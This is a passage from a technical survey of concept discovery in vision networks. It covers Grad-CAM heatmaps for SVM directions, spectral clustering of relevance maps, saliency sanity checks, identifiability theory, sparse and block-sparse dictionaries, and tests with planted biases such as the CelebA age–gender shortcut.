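| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The channel averages are 1.5 and 2, so the decision value is 2 × 1.5 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The weighted sums add up to 1, which is the decision value before the offset of 0.5 is subtracted. Only the top left remains in the heatmap. Both channels are also active at the bottom left, but their contributions cancel, so the heatmap doesn't show this activity.

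The analyst can reverse the sign of the gradients to see what pushes an image towards the negative side. Selvaraju and colleagues do this to find regions that count against a class. In the example, the reversed map has a value of 0.5 at both positions on the right.

The derivation depends on the averaging. If the SVM instead has a separate weight for every channel at every position, Grad-CAM averages each channel's weights over the grid. A channel with a weight of +1 on the left half and −1 on the right half then gets a weight of zero and contributes nothing to the map, however much it affects the score. Multiplying each activation by its own weight avoids this.

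Rescaling can also mislead. If every map is scaled so that its brightest point equals 1, an image with a barely positive score looks as convincing as one with a very high score. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to the attack, but it also means that the map can look much the same whether or not the network predicts the class.

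Layer-wise relevance propagation is the main alternative to Grad-CAM in this line of work. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) uses it to divide a network's output among the input pixels. The method works backwards from the output one layer at a time, and each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. Under this rule, the pixels' relevances add up to the output. Relevance propagation gives much finer maps than Grad-CAM, which stops at one layer and uses gradients to measure how the score would change instead of dividing it up. For an SVM with no offset on averaged channels, the two methods agree at the feature layer before Grad-CAM applies its ReLU, since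 both assign wₖAᵏᵢⱼ/Z to channel k at position (i, j).

### Grouping the heatmaps

A few hundred heatmaps are too many to compare by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues cluster them using a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). They compute a relevance map for each image, shrink the maps to a common small size, apply spectral clustering, and use the eigenvalues to decide which groupings to inspect. Shrinking speeds up the computation and makes small shifts in position matter less, though Grad-CAM maps are already small.

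Spectral clustering starts with similarities between pairs of items. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, suggests the Gaussian function as a reasonable default for points in ordinary space:

s = exp(−d²/(2σ²))

Here d is the distance between two heatmaps, treated as lists of numbers, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Each heatmap is a node in a graph, and the similarity between two heatmaps is the weight of the edge connecting them. The user can keep all the edges or only those from each heatmap to its nearest neighbours.

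The next step is to write the weights as a matrix W and form the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each node's total edge weight. For any list of values f, one per node,

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

This quantity is small when strongly connected nodes have similar values. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the orthogonal unit vectors that minimize it. They tend to be nearly constant within a tight group and to change between groups. To find k groups, the algorithm puts the first k eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix and runs k-means on the rows, each of which represents one heatmap.

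Suppose there are four heatmaps. The first and second have a similarity of 1, as do the third and fourth. The second and third have a similarity of 0.1, and the other pairs have none. The Laplacian is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The first eigenvector is 0.5 for every heatmap, and the second is about (0.52, 0.47, −0.47, −0.52). The first two heatmaps therefore have the rows (0.5, 0.52) and (0.5, 0.47), and the other two have (0.5, −0.47) and (0.5, −0.52), so k-means separates the pairs easily.

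Running k-means directly on the heatmaps would be simpler, but it favours compact, rounded groups, whereas spectral clustering can also group heatmaps linked in a chain. If a watermark appears at slightly different heights in a series of photographs, each heatmap overlaps with the next, so the whole series can form one group even though the first and last heatmaps do not overlap.

### How many groups

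K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not they exist. The eigenvalues can help the user choose that number. If a graph falls into k separate pieces, k of its eigenvalues are zero. If weak links join the pieces, those k eigenvalues stay close to zero and the next one is much larger. The eigengap heuristic therefore counts the eigenvalues before the largest gap. In the example, the gaps between successive eigenvalues are 0.095, 1.905 and 0.105. The largest comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups.

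The largest gap between eigenvalues becomes harder to identify as the groups merge. If the similarity between the second and third heatmaps rises from 0.1 to 1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The gaps after the second and third eigenvalues are equal, so the heuristic cannot distinguish between two and three groups. Von Luxburg found the same effect with 200 points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue was obvious when the distributions were narrow, harder to see when they were wider, and absent when they overlapped heavily. She points out that a person looking at the heavily overlapping data could not tell how many groups there were either.

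The position of a clear eigengap still depends on the similarity scale σ. Suppose six heatmaps lie along a line at 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21. With σ = 1, heatmaps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and those at a distance of 3 have a similarity of only 0.01. Three eigenvalues are close to zero and the fourth is about 1.2, which indicates three pairs. With σ = 4, the similarity at a distance of 3 rises to 0.75. Only two eigenvalues are then close to zero and the third is about 1.9, so the first four heatmaps form one group and the last two form another. Both groupings are correct at their own scale, and we can't tell from the eigengap which scale matches what a person would call a concept.

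A single σ also works poorly when some groups are tight and others loose. According to *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019), the eigengap works mainly when groups are well separated and fails on data with several scales, which is the usual case in practice. Von Luxburg recommends connecting each item to its nearest neighbours as a first choice, since this adapts to local density, and using enough neighbours to keep the graph connected or nearly so. Otherwise the algorithm may return the disconnected pieces as the groups. She cautions that none of her rules of thumb has a firm theoretical basis and that results can be quite sensitive to the graph.

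### When position replaces content

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what is there. If each map is 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, any two maps with different bright cells are a Euclidean distance of √2 apart. A watermark in the top left is then as far from the same watermark in the bottom right as from a wheel in the centre. A hoof and a wheel in the same place produce identical maps, so the maps can't distinguish them.

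SpRAy ran into the first problem when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to a classifier that recognised many horse pictures by a source tag. The tag appeared in two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. An analyst can merge two such clusters after looking at them. If a feature appeared in many positions, with few images for each, the groups might be too small to notice. Chains of overlapping maps can join these groups only if the positions vary gradually, but watermarks tend to sit in corners.

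One remedy is to use the heatmap to select features and cluster those instead. If Mᵢⱼ is the heatmap's value at a position and Aᵢⱼ is the list of channel activations there, the weighted average

v = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

describes the content of the highlighted region. In the 2-by-2 example, only the top left is highlighted, so v = (4, 0). If the same pattern appeared at the bottom right and nowhere else, v would still be (4, 0), and the two images would fall into the same cluster.

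The University of Pennsylvania's *AlignedCut* shows that spectral clustering can work directly on features, although it does not restrict them to a highlighted region. It builds one graph from image positions across several vision models and their layers. Channels from different models aren't comparable, so it first translates them into predicted responses of the human visual cortex. The clusters separate foreground from background in all the models, and also separate kinds of object in later layers.

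Discarding position loses useful information when position is part of the concept. SpRAy also revealed a network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of pictures, and comparing maps by position is well suited to finding a feature that always lies along the border. In *Clustering for Explainability*, Lambert, Soni and colleagues grouped the channels of a single layer first by their whole activation pattern and then by the location of their highest activation. On one measure of how well clusters separate, where 1 is best, k-means scored 0.64 with whole patterns and 0.43 with peak locations, but peak locations did better on two other measures. All three measures are geometric, so they can't establish which groups a person would recognise.

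### The assembled pipeline

The parts fit together in six steps, each with choices that affect the result.

1. Features: run the images through a trained network, record the channels of one layer, and average each channel over its positions. The user chooses the images, the network, the layer and any rescaling of the features.
2. Pseudo-labels: give each image a target of +1 or −1. The user chooses the source of the targets, such as clusters, the network's mistakes or the features of a second network. Clusters also require a clustering method and a number of clusters.
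3. SVM: train on some of the images and test on the rest. The user chooses the penalty C, the split, how to weight groups of unequal size, and how accurate the SVM must be for its direction to count as a candidate concept.
4. Heatmaps: compute ReLU((1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ) for images on the positive side. The user chooses the minimum decision value, the heatmap method, whether to keep negative values, and whether to rescale each map.
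5. Clusters: apply spectral clustering to the shrunken maps or to the features in the highlighted regions. The user chooses between these two inputs, and also the size of the maps, the similarity function and its scale, the kind of graph, the version of the Laplacian and the number of clusters.
6. Inspection: look at images from each cluster and decide whether they share something recognisable. The user chooses how many images to view, whether to draw them at random or take the most typical, who views them, and whether the viewers see the heatmaps.

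A user who adjusts more than twenty settings until the clusters look convincing is choosing the clusters by appearance. Writing down the settings in advance would help, as would checking which clusters remain after small changes to σ, C and the layer. Viewing random members of a cluster is a stricter check than viewing typical ones, because the most typical images usually resemble each other even in a poor cluster.

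The closest published method to this pipeline is in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same parts in a different order. It first applies spectral clustering to relevance maps for the network's own class score. When a cluster reveals an artefact, such as a watermark, the method trains a linear SVM to separate the activations of images with the artefact from those without it, then uses the SVM's direction to reduce the network's reliance on the artefact. Starting from the class score ties the search to the network's output. The pipeline above can also find patterns unrelated to any class, but its heatmaps don't show what the network does with those patterns.

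Reading eigenvalues by hand is feasible for twenty classes but not for the thousand in ImageNet, so Anders and colleagues also automate part of the search. They cluster each class's heatmaps in several ways, score how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread, and examine the classes with high average scores first. The scores are computed from the spectral coordinates, which already exaggerate any existing grouping, so they are better for ranking classes than for proving that any one class contains real groups.

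### Randomisation tests

A heatmap can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network learned. An edge detector, for example, doesn't use the network, yet its outlines resemble some published heatmaps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in a single layer at a time, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's heatmaps barely change in these tests, they cannot be explaining what the network learned.

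Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The maps from the two failing methods stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. It is popular, but anyone who wants sharper pictures from the pipeline should be wary of it.

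Grad-CAM did less well when Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look in local brightness and contrast. On a large ImageNet network, its maps were among those that changed least under randomisation by this measure, along with those of the two methods that failed. This may be because its maps are coarse, and two smooth blobs can score as similar even when they rank the positions differently. In the shuffled-label test, the Grad-CAM maps changed and became more fragmented.

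*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. In the standard set of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of the digit. The maps would then be similar because of the task, even if the method worked properly. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Plain gradients also passed. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM, so their results don't overturn its pass, but they make that pass weaker evidence that Grad-CAM is a good method,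 because nearly every method can pass the test.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that how the weights are randomised may also matter, but it found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges important shortcomings in tests that randomise from the output down, but still uses one as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. That seems right, since a failure is a good reason to distrust a heatmap, at least on tasks where the maps ought to differ, while a pass only removes one reason for distrust.

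### Explaining the SVM or the network

Applying the first test to the pipeline shows that the heatmap explains the SVM's decision rather than the network's, however good Grad-CAM is. The SVM's score doesn't depend on any layer after the one that supplies its features, so randomising all the later layers would ruin the network's predictions but leave the SVM's heatmap unchanged.

The two can differ completely. If the network in the 2-by-2 example computes a class score from the same two channel averages, with weights 1 and 2, the Grad-CAM map for the class has the values 1, 1, 2.5 and 1. It is brightest at the bottom left, where the SVM's map is zero. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity of the class score to the SVM's direction is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so moving the averages a short way in that direction would leave the class score unchanged, no matter how bright the SVM's heatmap is or how accurate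 the SVM is.

Making a class heatmap to compare with each SVM heatmap takes little extra work and would catch a mismatch like this one. Overlap between the two heatmaps is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the SVM and the network may respond to different features at the same position. If a label is printed across a cab's door, for example, both heatmaps might highlight the door, with the SVM responding to the lettering and the network to the paint.

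## What theory says unlabelled features can reveal

Different sets of concepts can fit the same features equally well. Concepts are identifiable if only one set is consistent with the distribution of the features, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the concepts. Identifiability depends on the distribution itself, so collecting more images won't make unidentifiable concepts identifiable. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proposes identifiability as a minimal requirement for any concept discovery method.

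### Two factors that no method can tell apart

Suppose that redness, s₁, and stripedness, s₂, vary independently across a set of pictures. Each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and a layer stores each in its own feature. The density of the points in feature space is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is perfectly round. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

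u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2  and  v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The new quantities are also independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who sees only the points cannot tell whether the underlying factors are redness and stripedness or the mixtures u, "red and striped", and v, "red but not striped". Rotating the axes by any other angle would give factors that fit the data equally well. If a method returns one particular pair of axes, the choice must come from an added assumption or a random starting value.

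If redness varied more than stripedness, the cloud would be an ellipse with a distinct long axis. This shape would still not identify the factors, because a network can stretch and mix them when it maps them to feature space. Two equally variable factors could produce the same ellipse if the network stretched them along that axis.

Skewness distinguishes the original axes from rotated ones when the factors are skewed. If s₁ and s₂ are independent with variance 1 and both have skewness κ, the skewness along an axis at angle θ is κ(cos³θ + sin³θ). Its magnitude reaches |κ| only along the original axes. The skewness is 0.71κ at 45 degrees and zero along v. Gaussian factors have κ = 0, so the skewness is zero at every angle.

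Sparse factors, which are absent from most pictures, also make it possible to distinguish the true axes from rotated ones. Suppose each factor is exactly zero in 90% of pictures and otherwise follows a Gaussian with variance 10, so its overall variance is still 1. Then 81% of pictures show neither factor, 18% show exactly one, and 1% show both. Most points away from the origin therefore lie on the true axes, forming a cross. The average fourth power, which is large for distributions with heavy tails, is 30 along the axes and 16.5 along the diagonals, compared with 3 in every direction for the round Gaussian cloud.

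Independent component analysis is a family of methods that use such differences. Comon proved in 1994 that if the features are a linear, one-to-one mixture of independent factors, and at most one factor is Gaussian, then their distribution determines the factors up to order, scale and sign.

### The impossibility result

Comon's theorem depends on linear mixing. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that without some such restriction the factors are not identifiable, whatever their distribution. Let z be a list of at least two independent factors with density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each component of f(z) changes with every component of z. If some process turns z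 into images, another process can turn f(z) into the same images. A method that perfectly separates the factors of one process therefore mixes up all the factors of the other.

The rotation example shows how to build such a function. The function stretches each factor until it follows a Gaussian, rotates the factors, and then undoes the stretching. For example, if two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have values 0.9 and 0.5, the matching points on a standard Gaussian are 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation gives 0.91 and 0.91, and undoing the stretching gives about 0.82 and 0.82. The new factors are again independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each depends on both of the old ones. The same construction works for skewed or sparse factors, because stretching can turn any continuous distribution into a Gaussian.

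The theorem assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. It also places no limits on how the images are generated, whereas real images may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs built-in assumptions that match the data.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with known factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Their models learned from images alone. Concept discovery usually starts from a network that may have been trained with class labels or captions, so their result does not directly apply to it.

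### Concept extraction as identifying a generative model

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) puts such results into a common form. It describes a candidate explanation of the features as a pair (Q, K), where Q is a probability distribution over concepts and K is a rule, possibly with random noise, that turns concepts into features. A concept extractor reverses K, inferring probable concepts from features. But two pairs can produce the same features and still imply different extractors.

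They give a small example in which a feature is "high" in half of all images and "low" in the other half. One possible explanation is that a concept is present in half of the images and always makes the feature high. Another is that the concept is present in three quarters of the images and makes the feature high two times out of three, while the feature is always low in images without it. Both explanations predict "high" half the time. But when the feature is low, the concept is certainly absent under the first explanation and has an even chance of being present under the second.

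Their main theorem reduces identifiability to comparing two lists of transformations of the concepts. The first contains every transformation that keeps the concept distribution within the assumptions, and the second contains every transformation that an allowed rule K could compensate for. Only transformations on both lists remain ambiguous. The theorem requires every allowed rule to be a continuous one-to-one function followed by the same kind of noise, which excludes the high-and-low example.

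In the rotation example, a linear rule can compensate for any invertible linear transformation. If the concepts must be independent and have variance 1, only rotations and reflections remain possible. If, in addition, at most one concept can be Gaussian, only changes of order and sign remain. Squires and Ravikumar mention only order, but reversing a concept's sign doesn't affect its independence, its variance or whether it is Gaussian. The table below lists this case and others.

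| Assumed concepts | Assumed rule from concepts to features | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 1 | Linear, one-to-one | Rotation, order and sign |
| Independent, variance 1, at most one Gaussian | Linear, one-to-one | Order and sign |
| Independent | Any one-to-one function | Almost everything, by Locatello and colleagues' theorem |
| At most s present at once | Linear, with any 2s directions linearly independent | Order and scale |
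| Exactly one of a fixed number of groups | A different Gaussian cloud for each group | The names of the groups |

The row on sparse concepts is the closest to sparse autoencoders. Suppose two different combinations of concepts, each with at most s present, gave the same activation vector. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2s concept directions that equals zero. This is impossible if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, so each vector then comes from only one combination. For example, any two of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are linearly independent. If only one concept appears at a time, the data lie on three lines that reveal the directions. If two can appear together, the point (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together.

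This guarantee also requires that every combination of up to s concepts can occur. If trunks and tusks always appear together in varying amounts, their two directions span a plane, and sparsity can't determine which pair of axes in that plane represents the two concepts.

The guarantee does not cover most methods in use. An ordinary sparse autoencoder does not force its directions to be independent in the required way. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking for this independence after training. An exact check is computationally infeasible for large dictionaries, although faster tests can sometimes confirm the condition. Passing would show only that no other model satisfying the same assumptions fits equally well. The theorem also applies to the full distribution, not a finite sample, and it doesn't establish that training will find the unique solution. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same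 data with different random seeds can learn quite different dictionaries. Squires and Ravikumar also leave open what happens when no allowed model fits the features exactly, which is probably the normal case.

An identifiable concept may also be neither meaningful nor faithful, since the theorem can show only that there is one answer under the assumptions.

Extra information can replace some of the assumptions. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) uses data from several environments, and the number of environments it needs grows with the dimension of the concepts of interest rather than the total number of factors. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) uses observed attributes that change how the concepts are distributed.

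### What data augmentation reveals

Many vision networks get extra information from data augmentation, which creates altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping or rotating it. In self-supervised training, the network learns without class labels, often by giving altered copies of the same image similar features. *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, 2024) studies when this makes groups of images linearly separable.

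Wang first considers two groups that each form a smooth d-dimensional surface, with a smallest distance δ between them. The representation comes from eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian, as in spectral clustering. With n unlabelled images, the groups become linearly separable if δ is much larger than

(log n / n)^(1/d)

If δ is less than a small constant times this quantity, no method can reliably tell two groups from one. This is because sampled points have gaps between them, and a real gap between two groups is noticeable only if it is larger than these.

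If only d_s of the d dimensions describe what the image shows, and augmentation varies the rest, a method that treats altered copies as equivalent can ignore the varying dimensions. The exponent then improves from 1/d to 1/d_s. Without the constants, the threshold for a million images is about 0.33 when d = 10 and 0.004 when d_s = 2. Reaching 0.004 without augmentation would take roughly 10²⁶ images. Wang proves a matching lower limit for this case too, so no method can do substantially better with the same augmentations.

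The improvement depends on someone having decided which changes don't matter. If the augmentations alter colours at random, training pushes the network to discard colour, and a colour concept may become harder to find in its features. Wang's proof also concerns a particular graph-based method, not the large networks in common use, and it assumes a gap between the groups. Brightness, for example, varies continuously and may not have such a gap.

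Linear separability does not determine which grouping is a concept, either. Wang gives the example of blue shirts, blue dresses, red shirts and red dresses. Under his definition, a representation is linearly separable only if a flat boundary can separate the two labels in all 16 ways of assigning them to these four groups. "Blue against red" is then separable, but so is "blue shirts and red dresses against the rest". This resembles Cover's result on arbitrary labels, except that it applies to whole groups and so carries over to new images. An SVM can separate either grouping with high held-out accuracy, so the preference for "blue" has to be based on something other than that accuracy.

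### Concepts as regions

So far, each concept has been either a group of images or a single number stored along a direction. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, stores concepts in the second way. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and produces 768 activations for each. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations, with 32,000 directions of which only eight could be active for any patch. It reconstructed more than 88% of the activations' variance.

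The directions did not quite fit superposition as Elhage and colleagues describe it. Most were nearly orthogonal, but some formed tight clusters and others came in opposite pairs. Three directions that tracked the position of a patch were active far more often than a sparse code would allow.

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, named after the Minkowski sum, which adds two regions by adding every point in one to every point in the other. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of points from several regions, each consisting of all weighted averages of a few landmarks. A patch showing a rabbit might be the sum of a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals, a point near "left" in a region for position, and a point near "foreground" in a region for depth. A concept is then a landmark or the area around it, and an activation can get only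 so close to it, whereas it could move along a direction without limit.

The way attention works is one reason to expect this geometry. DINOv2 is a transformer, so each of its attention heads outputs a weighted average of vectors from different patches, with positive weights that add up to 1. Each head's output therefore lies in a region of the kind just described, and the layer adds these outputs together. However, this argument applies only to the output of attention, and the activations also pass through other kinds of layer.

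The experimental evidence is preliminary. Straight lines between activations left the area occupied by real data, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it, but any curved set of points would give this result. Mixtures of about ten landmarks per image also reconstructed the activations at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. This second result fits the hypothesis better.

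The regions cannot be uniquely recovered from their sum. A regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles, so the same shape could come from three concepts with two landmarks each or two concepts with three landmarks each. Fel and colleagues suggest that attention weights and the outputs of individual heads might distinguish such cases, which would mean looking beyond the activations of a single layer.

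### Concepts as subspaces

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept several directions instead of one. Its block-sparse featurizers resemble sparse autoencoders, but group the dictionary into blocks of b directions. The simplest version reconstructs each activation vector from only the k most active blocks. The b values for block g form a vector z_g, whose length shows how strongly the concept is present and whose direction shows which variety of the concept it is. For instance, a block for curves could represent a curve's angle as a position on a circle.

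The rotation problem also occurs inside each block. Rotating a block's axes and adjusting z_g to match leaves the block's contribution unchanged, so its individual directions have no meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore treat the whole subspace as the concept. To choose axes for display, they use principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them.

They tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. On average, the block that best indicated a shape's presence recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance in that shape's contribution, depending on the version of the method. A sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, even though it could use its best directions for each shape, up to the number in a block. The data followed the new method's assumptions, which gave it a clear advantage,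 but the comparison shows that a dictionary of separate directions can capture a concept poorly when the concept has several dimensions.

For real features, they compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. A block needs only one label for all its directions. Choosing 4 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, while choosing 12 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 110. Blocks save bits overall only if their directions tend to be active together, because otherwise describing the remaining errors takes more bits. On DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block. Even with 16 directions available, the average block effectively used only two to four.

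Their clearest example is InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Sparse autoencoders also divide the angles among many directions. A single block covered all the angles, and three patterns accounted for 89% of its variance. The patterns repeat after a full turn, half a turn and a third of a turn of the curve. An analyst who saw only the separate directions could easily have mistaken one continuous property for a dozen concepts.

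### What remains of the linear view

A subspace is still linear. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* defines a concept as a linear map of any dimension and builds it from one-dimensional "atoms", so a concept can have several dimensions and still be made of directions. Elhage and colleagues' argument that the next layer can easily read a direction also still holds. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post about the same work, Fel, Kowal and Byun acknowledge that the straight-line assumption is surprisingly powerful and doubt that blocks will suit every domain. Eight directions per patch explain 88% of the variance in DINOv2, which is a considerable success.

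Whether one direction is enough depends on the question. If curve angles lie on a circle, one direction can separate curves that open upwards from curves that open downwards, but representing the angle takes at least two. One direction may also fail to detect whether there is a curve at all. Suppose images without curves lie at the centre of the circle. A linear classifier's decision value there is the average of its values around the circle, so it cannot be lower than all of them. No straight line in the circle's plane can therefore separate "curve" from "no curve", although distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

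### Consequences for SVMs and clusters

If a concept is a direction in feature space, a linear SVM is the right tool, as long as the pseudo-labels match the concept. Even in this simple case, clustering often won't produce such labels, because it assigns each image to one group, while an image can show several concepts at once. Ten independent yes-or-no concepts give 1,024 combinations, and running k-means with ten clusters will not recover the ten concepts. The guarantee for Gaussian groups in the table does not apply here because it assumes that each image belongs to exactly one group.

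Cornet and colleagues' clustered differences are better suited to this case. If two images differ only in their stripes, subtracting one activation vector from the other leaves the striped direction, and the same difference can recur across many pairs. But with a circular concept, the difference between two images is a line across the circle, and such lines point in every direction in the plane, so there may be no recurring difference to find.

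When a concept fills a subspace, a linear SVM finds only one direction in it, and the training targets determine which one. For example, if curves at different angles form a circle in feature space, k-means would cut the circle into arcs, and an SVM could predict each arc accurately even though all the arcs belong to one concept. Spectral clustering can keep the circle together because it links neighbouring points. It works best when little else varies, because other concepts spread the points out and can hide the circle. Measuring similarity within one block's subspace would avoid much of this interference.

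If concepts are landmarks, an SVM can still work. A flat boundary can always separate one corner of a region from the others, so it can separate "rabbit" from the animals at the other corners of the animal region. But position and depth also shift each activation, and the boundary fails if these shifts are larger than the gap between the corners. K-means centres tend to lie inside the region instead of at a corner, because each is an average of activations. This makes k-means a weaker fit for landmarks than its use of closeness to a point suggests.

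## Tests with planted concepts and random controls

The guarantees for recovering concepts depend on assumptions that researchers can rarely check in a real network, but they can test a method on a case with a known answer. They plant a pattern in the data or the model and see whether the method recovers it. For example, they might add a watermark to most of the zebra photographs in a training set, train a network, confirm that it relies on the watermark, and check whether any candidate concept matches it. A complete test also removes the structure that the method is supposed to find, by using random labels, random directions or an untrained network, to see whether the method still reports concepts.

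The planted-concept test and the random-control test are each easy to pass alone. A method that returns thousands of directions will probably include one close to the planted pattern, and a method that never reports anything will pass every random control.

### A planted link between age and gender

Jain and colleagues tested their SVMs, which predict a classifier's mistakes from CLIP features, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes. They picked 24,812 old men and as many young women, but only 6,203 each of old women and young men, and trained a network to tell old faces from young ones. The network learned to use gender as a shortcut for age. It correctly classified 90.4% of old men and 91.5% of young women, but only 54.2% of old women and 56.8% of young men, where guessing would give 50%.

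They then trained an SVM for each class on separate images, 1,795 from each of the four groups. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely mistakes. (These groups were 20% of the training set, so the 33% presumably refers to the test images.) The SVMs had no gender labels, so they recovered the planted pattern from the mistakes alone. However, the 89% doesn't show how many of the old women and young men the SVMs missed.

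A user without gender labels couldn't build a held-out set with equal numbers of men and women in each class. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a held-out set as skewed as the training data, containing 810 images from each hard group and 3,240 from each easy one. The SVMs still found gender and picked out the hard groups better than the network's confidence did.

The next test varied the strength of the planted pattern by changing the ratio of easy to hard images from 1:1 up to 8:1, and the SVMs' held-out accuracy rose closely with the ratio. The same happened with handwritten digits when a red or green tint revealed the label in a growing share of the training images. Held-out accuracy can therefore rank classes by how serious a bias is likely to be. Choosing a cut-off is harder, because networks also make predictable mistakes on images that are simply difficult.

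Jain and colleagues added light noise to 10% of the ImageNet training images and half of the test images. Accuracy was 48.9% on the whole test set and 43.0% on the noisy part. The SVMs flagged noisy images more reliably than the network's confidence did, but the images they ranked as hardest weren't all noisy. Some images of tench, a kind of fish, seemed to be hard because the fish was in an odd position.

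### Missing beavers

A classifier can also fail on a group because it has seen too few examples of it, even without a spurious feature. Jain and colleagues tested whether their SVMs could detect this kind of failure using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 20 broad classes, each containing five kinds of object. In each class, they removed 75% of the training pictures of one kind, such as the beavers in "aquatic mammals", and trained a network to predict the broad class. The SVMs identified the depleted kind more consistently than the network's confidence did. When the researchers compared each SVM's direction with captions for the five kinds, the depleted kind ranked first in 16 of the 20 classes, while random guessing would put it first in about four.

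The test was easier than it looks, because the researchers removed whichever kind a network trained on the full data already handled worst. A method that always found the hardest kind would have passed even if the removal had changed nothing. However, the SVMs' average held-out accuracy rose as the researchers removed a larger fraction, which natural difficulty can't explain.

On CelebA, the SVMs also outperformed Domino, an earlier method that finds groups of difficult images by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to CLIP features. Jain and colleagues ran Domino with two clusters and its recommended settings. Both methods found gender, but the SVMs selected the hard groups more consistently. The experiment planted exactly one weakness per class, which suits an SVM best because an SVM gives a single direction. Domino can return several clusters for one class, so it can separate unrelated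 weaknesses, but this test couldn't show that advantage.

### What CLIP features cost

Jain and colleagues chose CLIP because they expected a classifier's own features to reflect memorised training images. They checked this by repeating the CelebA test in two other feature spaces. Features from Inception V3, a network trained on ImageNet, worked only slightly worse than CLIP's. With features from the classifier's own second-to-last layer, the SVM's ranking closely followed the classifier's confidence, so the SVM added little. The classifier had also fitted its training data perfectly, and the SVM predicted that the classifier would be right about every training image, including those from the hard groups.

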